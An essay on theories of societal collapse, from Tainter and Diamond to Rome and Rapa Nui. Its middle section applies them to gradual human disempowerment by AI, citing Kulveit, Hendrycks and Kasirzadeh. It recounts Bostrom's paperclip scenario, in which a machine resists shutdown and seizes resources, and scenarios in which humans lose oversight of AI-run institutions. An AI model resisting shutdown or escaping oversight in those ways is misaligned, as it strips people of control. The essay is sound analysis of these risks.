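# Theories of societal collapse and the gradual loss of institutional capacity under AI

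## What historians and archaeologists mean by collapse

Societal collapse is the rapid breakdown of a society's political and social organisation. Cities empty, trade shrinks, and the central government gives way to several small states or none. The western Roman Empire is the best-known case, and archaeologists have described similar breakdowns in Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus Valley, Central America and the Andes. Some blame drought or deforestation, while others blame complexity that takes more resources to maintain than it yields, a surplus of ambitious people competing for elite positions, or institutions that decay from within.

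Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI systems to take over work and decisions a little at a time, until people have hardly any influence left over the economy, culture and the state. They call this gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without a war, a famine or a machine uprising. Whether past collapses are any guide to it depends on what counts as a collapse, and scholars have argued about that for decades.

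### Two definitions

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter gave the definition that later writers quote most: a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or growing towards it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, Charlemagne's short-lived realm in western Europe, which he considers a failed attempt at empire-building. "Rapid" means within a few decades. He calls slower or smaller losses weakness and decline.

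Complexity, in this sense, is the number of specialised roles, levels of authority, rules and organisations in a society, and the links between them. Tainter notes that a hunter-gatherer society has at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations alone. He also separates inequality, the vertical ranking of people, from heterogeneity, the variety of a society's parts and how people are spread among them. The two do not always rise together.

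Large societies tend to be made up of smaller units, such as villages or provinces, that once ran their own affairs and could do so again. When the higher levels of organisation disappear, people often fall back on these units. Tainter's signs of collapse follow from this: less specialisation, less central direction, less trade and information passing between regions, little new monumental building, and a smaller territory under any one government. Population usually drops too, but he treats this as something that accompanies collapse, perhaps as a cause or a consequence.

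The geographer Jared Diamond brought the subject to a mass readership with his book *Collapse* (2005). In his account of the book, reprinted in RealKM's *Collapse*, he defines a collapse as a drastic fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, across a considerable area and for an extended time. He excludes the American downturn of 2008 and Ireland's population loss in the famine of 1846–51, which he regards as temporary. To explain a particular case, he uses a checklist of five factors: the society's damage to its environment, climate change from outside, trouble with friendly trading partners, hostile neighbours, and the society's own institutions.

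Tainter doubted that a complex society would watch its resources run down without acting. Diamond replied that societies have done this many times, sometimes because nobody noticed the problem early on and sometimes because people with a stake in it refused to deal with it.

The definitions also differ on timing. Tainter limits how long the decline can take, while Diamond requires only that the loss last. Tainter's definition is more useful for questions about government because it doesn't count population loss alone as collapse, and a plague can halve a population while judges and tax collectors keep working.

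### Events that resemble collapse

A state can survive the end of a dynasty. Around 1985 BCE an Egyptian vizier took the throne by force as Amenemhet I and founded the Twelfth Dynasty. The geographer Karl Butzer recounts in *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012) that the kingdom survived both this usurpation and Amenemhet's later assassination. A country can also lose its empire and keep its government at home. Tainter distinguishes the Spanish, French and British empires from most of his cases for this reason.

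Conquest causes collapse only when the conqueror fails to keep or replace the machinery of the conquered state. In the 630s CE, Arab armies destroyed the Sasanid Empire, which had ruled Persia and Mesopotamia. The new rulers replaced its administration and abandoned its irrigation network, and the canals they dug watered less than half the area the old ones had. Butzer counts this as a collapse, but Mesopotamia recovered quickly enough to become the heartland of another great empire, the Abbasid Empire, after 750.

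Civil war is also distinct from collapse. Rome nearly broke apart in the third century under civil wars, plague and invasion, but the emperors Diocletian and Constantine then restored order. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of past crises that tracks thirteen outcomes, with civil war, mass death, and collapse or fragmentation listed separately. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis drawing on 168 cases, reports that these outcomes were uncorrelated with one another, so a historian could not infer from civil war alone that a state broke up.

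State failure usually means that a government still exists on paper but no longer keeps order or runs basic services. It can set in within weeks. Tainter quotes Casson, an eyewitness who described Istanbul in 1918, about three weeks after the Turkish civil authorities stopped work. Trams were abandoned, the water was unsafe, corpses lay at street corners, and policemen lived by blackmailing the residents. The city recovered, so this was not a collapse in Diamond's sense.

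Slow decline is the hardest to distinguish from collapse, because the two differ in speed and the dating is often poor. The Ottoman and Spanish empires declined over two or three centuries, and historians seldom call either a collapse. Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020), ten historians, archaeologists and environmental scientists who object to loose use of the word, think good records are part of the reason. Scholars can follow the separate steps of a decline when the records are rich, but a change that took many lifetimes looks sudden when they are sparse.

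### Rome, the Maya and Rapa Nui

The western Roman Empire had its own emperors from the final division of 395 until 476, when the general Odoacer deposed the last one. Much of Roman life continued under the kings who replaced them. People kept speaking Latin, bishops kept their offices, and the kings drew on Roman law. Haldon and colleagues conclude that the word "collapse" misrepresents the period, and they stress how little most inhabitants would have noticed. By the later fifth century most people had never known the empire in its full form, and they took what they saw for the old world "under new management". Sieges and massacres did happen, but only in a handful of places at any one time, and the surviving laments come from a tiny literate elite.

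That is good evidence of how people experienced the change, but weaker evidence of what happened to the state. A farmer can carry on as before while the army and administration that linked his province to others cease to exist. The West lost both over a huge area and for a long time, so it easily meets Diamond's definition. It clearly lost complexity, but it meets Tainter's definition less well because eighty-one years is a long time to count as "a few decades". Regions also fared very differently. Tainter again quotes Casson, who says that in Britain people had burnt, looted or deserted the villas and most of the towns by AD 500.

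The Classic Maya built their cities in the lowland forests of what are now Guatemala and its neighbours. Building peaked in the first half of the eighth century. Then the cities of the southern lowlands failed one after another, and by about 900 political and ceremonial life on the old scale had ended there. Some writers object to the word "collapse" because the Maya never vanished. Cities survived farther north, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

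Neither fact shows that the inhabitants of the southern cities escaped harm. Tainter reports that the region lost a major part of its population, through death or emigration. Diamond notes that archaeologists have found no sign of a mass influx into the northern cities, and he considers the fate of the millions who lived in the south an unsolved question. Dunning (2012) found that people abandoned many communities even in the lower-lying areas with year-round water, which scholars had supposed to be more resilient. The Maya people survived the loss of their southern states, but nobody knows what happened to most of those states' citizens.

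Researchers disagree about whether Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, collapsed at all. Polynesian settlers had reached the island by about 1250 and later raised its giant stone statues. In the account that Diamond's book made famous, a population of perhaps 15,000 stripped the island of trees, ran short of food and turned to war and cannibalism, and most of them had died before the first Europeans landed in 1722. Eighteenth-century European visitors estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000, which on this account would be the 10 to 20 percent who survived.

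*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim that the island's population crashed in the 1600s. The team sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived after the supposed crash and whose remains are in a Paris museum. A severe crash leaves a trace in the survivors' descendants, because a small group of ancestors passes on distinctive combinations of neighbouring genetic variants. The team used these combinations to estimate how the breeding population had changed over the previous hundred generations. It was smallest about 28 generations before these people were born, which the team links to the settling of the island, and it grew steadily afterwards.

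Different histories can produce similar curves, so the team then simulated many histories, varying the severity of a second crash in the 1600s, and ran the same analysis on the simulated genomes. Histories in which half the people or fewer survived that crash did not fit the real data, and the best fit had no crash in the 1600s.

Further evidence comes from a June 2024 study, mentioned in Abandoned Spaces (2024), which found that Easter Island's rock gardens could never have fed a large population. The island's undisputed catastrophe came from outside. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders carried off a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110.

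The genetic result has limits that some of the publicity left out. It does not rule out a loss of perhaps a quarter of the population. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues state that it also cannot measure ecological damage, and they accept that the islanders helped to deforest the island, probably along with rats. Diamond cites soil evidence of widespread felling and burning long before any European arrived. The genomes do not contradict that evidence, but they undermine the inference from deforestation to mass death. DNA cannot show whether the social order that organised the carving of statues broke down quickly, so whether the island collapsed under Tainter's definition remains open. Rapa Nui is now a poor example of a society that destroyed itself, and anyone who still uses it as a warning should leave out the population crash.

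### Collapse or transformation

The genetic study's lead author called the idea of ecological suicide part of "a colonial narrative" in an interview with the University of Copenhagen (2024). Many archaeologists share this suspicion, and some would rather give up the word collapse. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse*, a volume written largely against Diamond. According to the summary by the bookseller NHBS, the volume argues that the recurring theme of human history is resilience, the ability of a society to absorb a shock and keep its main functions. Diamond reviewed the volume for *Nature* and alleged factual errors. McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010) objected in *Requesting Full Disclosure and Correction of Factual Errors* that his piece "masquerades as an impartial book review".

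Guy Middleton, in *Understanding Collapse* (2017), argues that modern writers have built misleading myths around past collapses and overlooked the choices that ancient communities made. Butzer compared five cases from Africa and the Near East and found that collapse has many causes, is rarely abrupt, and often ends with surviving elites rallying behind a new ruler to rebuild. Even *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, a paper about one of the more dramatic Bronze Age collapses, acknowledges that total collapse is rare. More often, a political system ends while much of the society it governed continues.

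Ronald Faulseit, whose survey of the debate appears in P2P Foundation's *Resilience and Revitalization After Collapse*, thinks the two sides are partly failing to address each other's arguments. Scholars who compare many societies look for common patterns of breakdown, while those who know one society closely see how much of it carried on. He seems right to regret that this difference has made the study of collapse and the study of resilience competing approaches.

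The end of a central government is still a real event that harms people. Butzer's own material on Egypt is better evidence of this than anything his opponents offer. After the long reign of Pepi II ended around 2184 BCE, royal authority broke down almost at once. About twenty powerless kings followed in some two decades, and the country split among feuding provinces. The tomb inscription of one southern governor, Ankhtifi, describes civil war, famine, cannibalism and starving people wandering in search of food. Butzer doubts that this description was figurative, since nobody had used that list of woes as a literary convention before. Fighting continued on and off for about three hundred years.

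In the same period, wealth spread to new provincial centres, and local economies and arts grew. The social scientist Luke Kemp argues that collapse left many people better off. Historians can accurately describe the episode as either a transformation or a collapse, though people who lived through it, such as Ankhtifi's neighbours, would have had reason to care about the difference.

### Working institutions and answerable ones

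Neither side in this dispute gives much attention to whether the governed had any say. That question matters a great deal for a comparison with AI, as the example of an ordinary tax office shows.

An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules through which a society acts and settles disputes. A tax office is one example, and it remains as its assessors, auditors and appeal officers come and go. Institutional capacity is an institution's ability to make decisions, carry them out and correct its mistakes. For a tax office, that means working out what each person owes, collecting it, and refunding anyone it overcharged. Popular control is the ability of the people who pay to change what the office does, for instance by electing a government that will cut the rate or winning a court case against an unlawful rule.

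A tax office can lose its ability to do its work while the public still controls it, or keep that ability while the public loses control. If its records decay and its experienced staff leave until it collects half of what people owe, voters may still choose the tax rate freely, but their choice has little effect. In the other case, the office issues every bill correctly and fixes errors within a day, but no election, lawsuit or protest can change what it charges or how the state spends the money.

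Studies of collapse are good at detecting the loss of capacity. Tainter reports that in parts of Mesopotamia, between the seventh and tenth centuries, tax revenue fell by 90 percent or more within a single lifetime, and the countryside became ungovernable. But an office that runs efficiently and answers to no one would not count as a loss by his measures. His signs of collapse include less central control and less regimentation of behaviour, so a state that increased its control over a powerless population would, if anything, be moving away from collapse.

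Most of the societies in this literature also had little popular control to lose. Old Kingdom Egypt had a capable bureaucracy under a ruler with supernatural authority, and when order returned after its collapse, the state was again a centralised autocracy. Butzer suspects that the new arrangements after a collapse were more often authoritarian than enlightened. He also warns against applying models of ancient collapse to present problems without adjustment, partly because modern populations have more information and more ways to take part in decisions.

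AI could in principle weaken the tax office's ability to do its job, or make the office excellent at its job but indifferent to the public. The historical evidence is mostly about states that stopped working, while the fear of gradual disempowerment is mostly about states that keep working without their people. Which findings about past societies, then, are relevant to societies that hand their work and decisions to AI?

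## How AI could gradually weaken self-government

Some writers on AI expect institutions to weaken gradually until a shock brings them down, while others expect institutions to keep running smoothly as people lose any say in what those institutions do.

Both ideas are alternatives to an older one, in which people lose control all at once. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which someone gives a machine far cleverer than any human the goal of making paperclips. To make more paperclips, the machine stops people from switching it off and seizes the world's resources. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this sudden loss of control the decisive pathway, in which one abrupt event leads to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity never recovers.

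### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems useful to them in two ways. They vote and choose what to buy, and the systems also depend on their work and thought.
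3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. A loss of influence over one system makes losses elsewhere more likely.
6. If the losses continue, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and they may have no way back.

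The argument rests mostly on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whether or not it holds elections. Its staff can also refuse orders. If AI systems do the clerical work, operate the weapons and earn most of the taxable profit, the government no longer has that reason to look after people, and its staff can't block orders by refusing them. Elections might continue, but voters would have few ways to pressure a government that ignored the results. Political scientists have tested part of this idea by studying rentier states, which get most of their income from sources, such as oil, that don't depend on their citizens' work.

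In the economy, firms make what ordinary people want because they have wages to spend. If wages shrink as a share of income, firms gain more by selling to each other or to the owners of AI systems. In culture, until recently, people wrote every news story, song and sermon and chose which ones to repeat. AI systems can now do much of the writing and some of the choosing, so ideas can spread that people would not have written or repeated themselves.

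Losses in one area can then worsen losses in the others. Firms that profit from automation can spend those profits lobbying against limits on it. If AI-written news presents the change as normal, fewer voters object. A government that by then collects more tax from AI firms than from wages has little reason to object on voters' behalf.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that alignment, making an AI system do what its developers or users intend, would not be enough to stop AI from gradually weakening self-government. A company's AI could follow its managers' instructions perfectly, and the managers might still use it to replace staff because competitors were doing the same. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, disagreed and pointed to corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Corrigible systems would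 keep a reversal technically possible, but they would not give the public a say if only the managers had the right to correct them.

A comment on the LessWrong page for the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a better objection. The commenter accepts that societies serve people partly because they rely on human work, but expects a few humans, or AI systems with bad goals, to end up with power, instead of everyone losing it. This seems right but incomplete. The paper explains why workers and voters would lose their leverage much better than it explains why the owners of the AI systems would. For the owners to lose control too, something has to push them to hand over their own decisions.

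### Dependence that builds through sensible decisions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that competition would gradually weaken people's ability to govern themselves. In its scenario, managers first let AI systems write emails and handle paperwork. Later the systems run whole projects and departments, and eventually supply chains too large for any person to follow. A firm that keeps human decision-makers falls behind firms that don't, and its attempts at oversight mostly fail because business now moves too fast for people to oversee. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take charge again.

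By then, switching the systems off would destroy livelihoods, much as shutting down a power grid would. Armies would also find it hard to give up AI, because a force without it would lose to one that had it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the process as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

Competition explains how even company owners and generals could lose control, but it explains less about institutions without competitors. A national tax office can't lose taxpayers to a faster one, so pressure on it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a budget cut or more AI-written appeals than its staff had time to read.

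Weak institutions may also help start the process. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes threats that damage people's ability to respond to them. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and bribes the police, and each success makes the next one easier. Such threats can weaken people's ability to understand the problem, act on it, or cooperate with one another. The essay also argues that the point of no return usually comes well before the worst harm, while the victims still have considerable power.

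A legislature that already ignores most voters, or a regulator with no technical staff, is unlikely to slow down a handover to AI that will weaken it further. Weak institutions would then be both a precondition and a result of disempowerment. This complicates the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who assume that institutions serve people fairly well at the outset. If they don't, less AI is needed to start the process, and it is harder to tell how much of the damage AI caused.

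### Lesser harms that end in a cascade

Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative pathway, in which many AI harms, none of them catastrophic alone, interact over the years and wear down a society's resilience. Then an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

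Manipulation comes from AI assistants that tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person reacts, until rational public debate is nearly impossible. Insecurity comes from criminals who hijack household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories that design deadlier pathogens, and fakes that people can't tell from real documents or messages from friends. Surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships, eroding trust and making people watch what they say.

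Automation has destabilised the economy by eliminating nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Systems that nobody has to explain or answer for infringe people's rights, for example through routine breaches of privacy and discriminatory profiling.

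Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become large. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

In the decisive pathway, a single superintelligence reaches every important system and the damage accelerates in one direction. In the accumulative pathway, many ordinary AI systems do local damage, which spreads through some connections but not others, and partial recoveries are possible. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of advanced AI development to guard against a superintelligence. For accumulating harms, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor their own sectors and share warnings.

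She also considers the historical objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become a global one within weeks, but poor evidence for an irreversible collapse, because governments kept governing throughout. The 2040 scenario stops at war and global dysfunction, and she gives no further argument that nobody could recover from that.

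### Where each scenario ends

These scenarios differ in whether institutions can still do their work and whether the public can change what those institutions do. Ancient Egypt is a useful comparison because it had a capable state and lost it after the reign of Pepi II, but its people had little say in government in either period.

| | The public can change what institutions do | The public cannot change what institutions do |
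|---|---|---|
| **Institutions work** | The starting point that Kulveit and colleagues assume | The endpoint for Kulveit and colleagues and for Hendrycks and colleagues; Egypt under the Old Kingdom |
| **Institutions fail** | None of these scenarios ends here | The endpoint for Kasirzadeh; a sudden takeover that destroys human society; Egypt after Pepi II |

Egypt's state lost capacity when it was already outside popular control, which is a move down the right-hand column. Theories of collapse mostly explain losses of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues instead fear that people will lose control of a state that still functions, which is a move from left to right along the top row. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, surveillance and manipulation first take away popular control while the state still functions, and then the cascade destroys the state's capacity. Research on collapse is therefore most useful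 for the last part of her scenario.

The two endings could happen at the same speed. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" only means slower than a sudden takeover. A change that took twenty or thirty years would still be rapid by Tainter's definition of collapse.

It could be hard to tell which row a society is in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high but people get little real benefit from it. Firms have too few people to check their AI systems' work, so they use other AI systems, which tend to miss the same errors. A government that could no longer catch its own mistakes would belong in the bottom row, even if its statistics suggested the top row.

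### Attempts to measure disempowerment

All of these scenarios rest on reasoning from incentives and present trends. The conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' work, *Position* (2025), is a position paper, which argues for a view. Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment, and Hendrycks and colleagues give the erosion of control only a few paragraphs. Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenarios leave out serious resistance. There have been few tests, and most concern individuals.

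The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on whether Claude might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels.

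Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on society and culture, and under 1 percent of those on software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but a change in who leaves ratings could explain it.

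Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. That result matters most for the wider argument, because consumer choice is one of the controls that Kulveit and colleagues list. If people like the conversations that weaken their judgement, their choices in the market won't protect them. The study does not show that anyone lost influence over an institution. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, and so spread distorted values through the economy and culture.

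Other researchers have modelled the loss of skill. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, represent human ability as a number *H* between 0 and 1, and the share of work that people delegate to AI as *D*. Ability then changes over time as follows:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The part before the minus sign represents learning, which requires practice and some existing skill, and the part after it represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small allowance for learning from scratch. In a companion equation, people delegate more whenever AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and more still when others are delegating.

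In the simulations, human ability stays above 0.8 as long as *K* is below 0.8, but then falls sharply, to 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 and 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. Taking the AI away afterwards hardly helps, because people have too little skill left to build on. Requiring people to do a fifth of tasks themselves preserves 92 percent more ability than in the baseline simulation.

Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing AI test scores by those of human experts, and GPT-4 had already passed 0.85 on that measure in March 2023. Their main evidence is a set of school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits these scores well with only three parameters. But nearly all the scores date from before capable chatbots, and Park and colleagues place older tools such as calculators in the safe region. The fit therefore can't confirm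 that the cliff exists.

People can also lose a skill without losing power. For example, Sharma and colleagues do not count someone as disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars but have GPS. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) avoids confusing the two by defining disempowerment as what a person could have achieved without an AI adviser minus what they can expect to achieve with one, both judged by their original goals. A positive result means that the adviser has left the person worse off. The definition does not cover advice that changes what people want, which Sharma and colleagues were also looking for.

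There are proposals for measuring disempowerment in institutions, but hardly any results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems. A small public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Such indicators are easy to gather but hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, a tax office that uses AI to explain bills to the public could have the same adoption rate as one that uses it to reject every appeal.

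Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) comes closer to measuring popular control. They recommend tracking how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and checking whether an organisation could still return its decisions to people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it.

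An auditor could check whether enough staff in a tax office still knew how to assess a tax bill without AI, and whether officials could overturn a rule that the AI systems recommended. But counting the humans in a coalition would not show whether the public had control, because all of them could be company owners in a group of five.

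## Tainter's theory of collapse from rising complexity costs

Tainter explained collapse as well as defining it. In his account, each time a state solves a problem, it adds soldiers, officials and rules that someone has to pay for. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the costs add up until the state has no reserves left. A setback that it would once have survived then brings it down.

### Four premises

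The first premise in Tainter's 1988 book is that societies are organisations for solving problems and usually solve them by becoming more complex. For example, a kingdom troubled by raiders raises a standing army, then needs tax collectors to fund the army and inspectors to watch the tax collectors. Adding complexity tends to solve problems quickly because each new office can build on existing ones.

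A more complex society needs more energy. For example, it has to feed soldiers and officials who don't grow their own food. Before fossil fuels, most of the energy came from human labour, so people had to work harder as their society became more complex.

The third premise is that a society needs more resources per person as it becomes more complex. A village headman can settle disputes in his spare time, but a province needs judges, clerks and auditors, all of whom the farmers have to feed.

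The marginal return on complexity often falls because people first use the solutions that take the least money or effort. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, gives an example from northern Greece, where an hour of farm work was about 15 times as productive when people put 200 hours a year into each hectare as when they put in 2,000. In medicine, the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000. The diseases that remain cost far more to cure, and each cure adds less to the average lifespan.

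Some spending brings no new benefit. Roman emperors gave free grain to citizens of the capital, and once people relied on it, the emperors had to keep paying for it just to prevent riots.

A society in this position faces two dangers. Its costs have used up its surplus, so it must meet a drought or an invasion out of its everyday budget. Its members also have less reason to support it. If a province pays heavy taxes for roads that nobody repairs and a frontier that nobody defends, its people may do better alone. They rebel, or they don't resist when an invader arrives. Tainter therefore calls collapse "an economizing process", in which people give up a form of organisation that costs more than it is worth to them. He thinks it is a clear disaster only for administrators and others who can't produce their own food.

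### A worked example

Suppose that a society spends *C* on complexity and gets a benefit of 20√*C* in return, both measured in tonnes of grain. Because of the square root, it has to spend four times as much to double the benefit. Its surplus is

$$N = 20\sqrt{C} - C$$

and one more unit of spending brings in about 10/√*C*. The numbers are invented to show the logic.

| Spending on complexity | Total benefit | Surplus | Return on one more unit | Surplus after a shock costing 80 |
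|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 2.00 | −5 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 | 0.67 | −5 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.50 | −80 |

The surplus peaks at 100, when *C* is also 100. At that point, one more unit of spending brings back exactly one unit of benefit. Beyond it, each addition is easy to defend because it still does some good, but it costs more than it returns. When *C* reaches 225, the total benefit is 50% higher than at the peak, but the surplus has fallen to 75. A shock costing 80 would have left the society with 20 to spare at the peak, but here it leaves a shortfall of 5. When *C* reaches 400, the costs of complexity equal its benefits, so the society has no surplus to absorb a shock.

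In the top row, a society spending 25 has the same surplus as one spending 225, at a ninth of the cost, so collapse can be a saving. Taxpayers at 225 would lose nothing by falling to 25 and would gain by stopping anywhere in between. But they would be no safer at 25, because the same shock would ruin them there too. Their best move would be a controlled reduction to 100.

The example also shows a gap in the argument. The marginal return falls from the first unit, but the society keeps getting richer until it spends 100, so falling returns alone are not a sign of danger. The danger starts when one more unit returns less than it costs, which is much harder to show for a real society.

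### Rome's budget

Rome is Tainter's main case, and its early wars paid for themselves. In 167 BCE the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. Annexing Pergamon, a kingdom in what is now western Turkey, doubled the state budget to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria in 63 BCE raised it to 340 million. Tainter calls such a windfall an energy subsidy, meaning a new supply of energy, or of the wealth that energy produces, beyond what a society can raise from its own yearly output.

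Rome could loot a conquered province's treasury only once but had to garrison the province for centuries. Expansion largely stopped under Augustus, the first emperor, and the government then depended mostly on the yearly harvest for revenue. Most emperors over the next three centuries ran short of money at some point.

Emperors made up the difference by putting less silver in the coins. In 64 CE Nero cut the silver in the denarius, the coin that paid the soldiers, from 98 to 93 percent. It averaged 76 percent under Marcus Aurelius (161–180) and 58 percent under Septimius Severus (193–211). By the 260s the antoninianus, a coin introduced at a face value of two denarii, was less than 5 percent silver. This let emperors pay for a war at once and leave the inflation to their successors. A measure of wheat that had cost half a denarius in the second century sold in Egypt for more than 10,000 denarii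 in 338.

The Roman army grew from just over 300,000 men before 235 to 400,000 in 284, and to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Emperor Diocletian may have doubled the size of the bureaucracy, and he split the empire among four rulers, each with his own court. This larger army and government defended roughly the same territory as before, or slightly less. These are Tainter's best figures because they show costs rising steeply while the main benefit, security, did not.

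Taxpayers bore the expense. One writer of the time complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. Peasants who owned their land owed about a third of their crop in tax. The state demanded the land tax whether or not anyone had farmed the land, and it could make one village pay another's tax. By the 370s, people had abandoned between a third and a half of the farmland in some provinces. In 378 a group of Balkan miners went over to the invading Visigoths. Tainter concludes that the western empire "could no longer afford the problem of its own existence".

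The silver figures show that emperors were short of money, but costly administration is only one possible reason. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, point out that Tainter's book never mentions the exhaustion of Rome's gold and silver mines in Spain. A plague that began in about 165 also killed up to a third of the people in some areas, leaving fewer to pay tax.

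Tainter's comparison of shocks is better evidence. The invasions that overwhelmed the West in the first decade of the fifth century were smaller than those the emperors Claudius II and Probus had defeated in the late third, so something about the empire must have changed. Tainter also contrasts Rome's recovery from its huge losses against Hannibal with the damage done by a relatively smaller defeat at Hadrianople in 378. This example is weaker, because the army destroyed there belonged to the eastern half of the empire, which survived for another thousand years.

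Tainter also argues that the Germanic kingdoms that replaced the western empire defended themselves better and at lower cost. Some did for a time, but by 541 Byzantium had conquered the Vandal kingdom in North Africa and most of Italy, and Arab and Berber armies overran Visigothic Spain from 711. North Africa's economy seems to have grown under the Vandals and declined once the empire's taxes returned, which fits the idea that collapse cuts costs rather better than the military record does.

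### Byzantium's retreat

Both halves of the empire had Diocletian's expensive government, but only the western half fell. Tainter attributes this to the West having about a third of the East's budget and a northern frontier more than twice as long. His explanation is plausible, but it relies much more on wealth and geography than on complexity.

The East, which historians call the Byzantine Empire, reached its own crisis in the seventh century. Arab armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, the empire's richest provinces, and later besieged Constantinople. The emperors could not do as Diocletian had done because too few taxpayers remained. They had already halved the army's pay in 616, and they halved it again around 659. When they could no longer afford that, they gave soldiers land in return for hereditary military service.

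The soldiers now fed themselves, so the empire needed a much smaller tax administration. The empire also merged provincial civil government into the army. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. Tainter argues that the soldiers also fought better because they were defending their own farms. The empire regained Greece in the eighth century, nearly doubled in size after 840, and reached the Danube again in the early eleventh century.

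In terms of the worked example, Byzantium moved from 225 back towards 100. Tainter considers this extremely rare, and thinks people accept such losses only when they can no longer keep up their old way of life. Simplification doesn't fully explain the recovery, because Byzantium's main rival, the Abbasid Empire, was breaking up by the later ninth century.

The case is awkward for Tainter, since what happened to Byzantium in those few decades meets his own definition of collapse. He calls it resilience because the state survived and recovered. The distinction is reasonable, but nobody could have drawn it in 660, when the outcome was not yet known.

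### Patents and research

Tainter also looks for falling returns in modern societies, above all in research. His 1988 book used figures from the economist Fritz Machlup in which American patents per scientist and engineer fell between 1900 and 1954. Machlup warned that inventors might just be patenting a smaller share of their inventions, especially on military projects. Tainter replied that the decline had begun long before the military programmes of the Second World War.

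Tainter later returned to the question with two colleagues. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used US Patent and Trademark Office records to study how many patents each inventor produced. In a companion chapter, *Productivity of Invention* (Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky, 2012), they concluded that the usual optimism about future innovation may be unwarranted.

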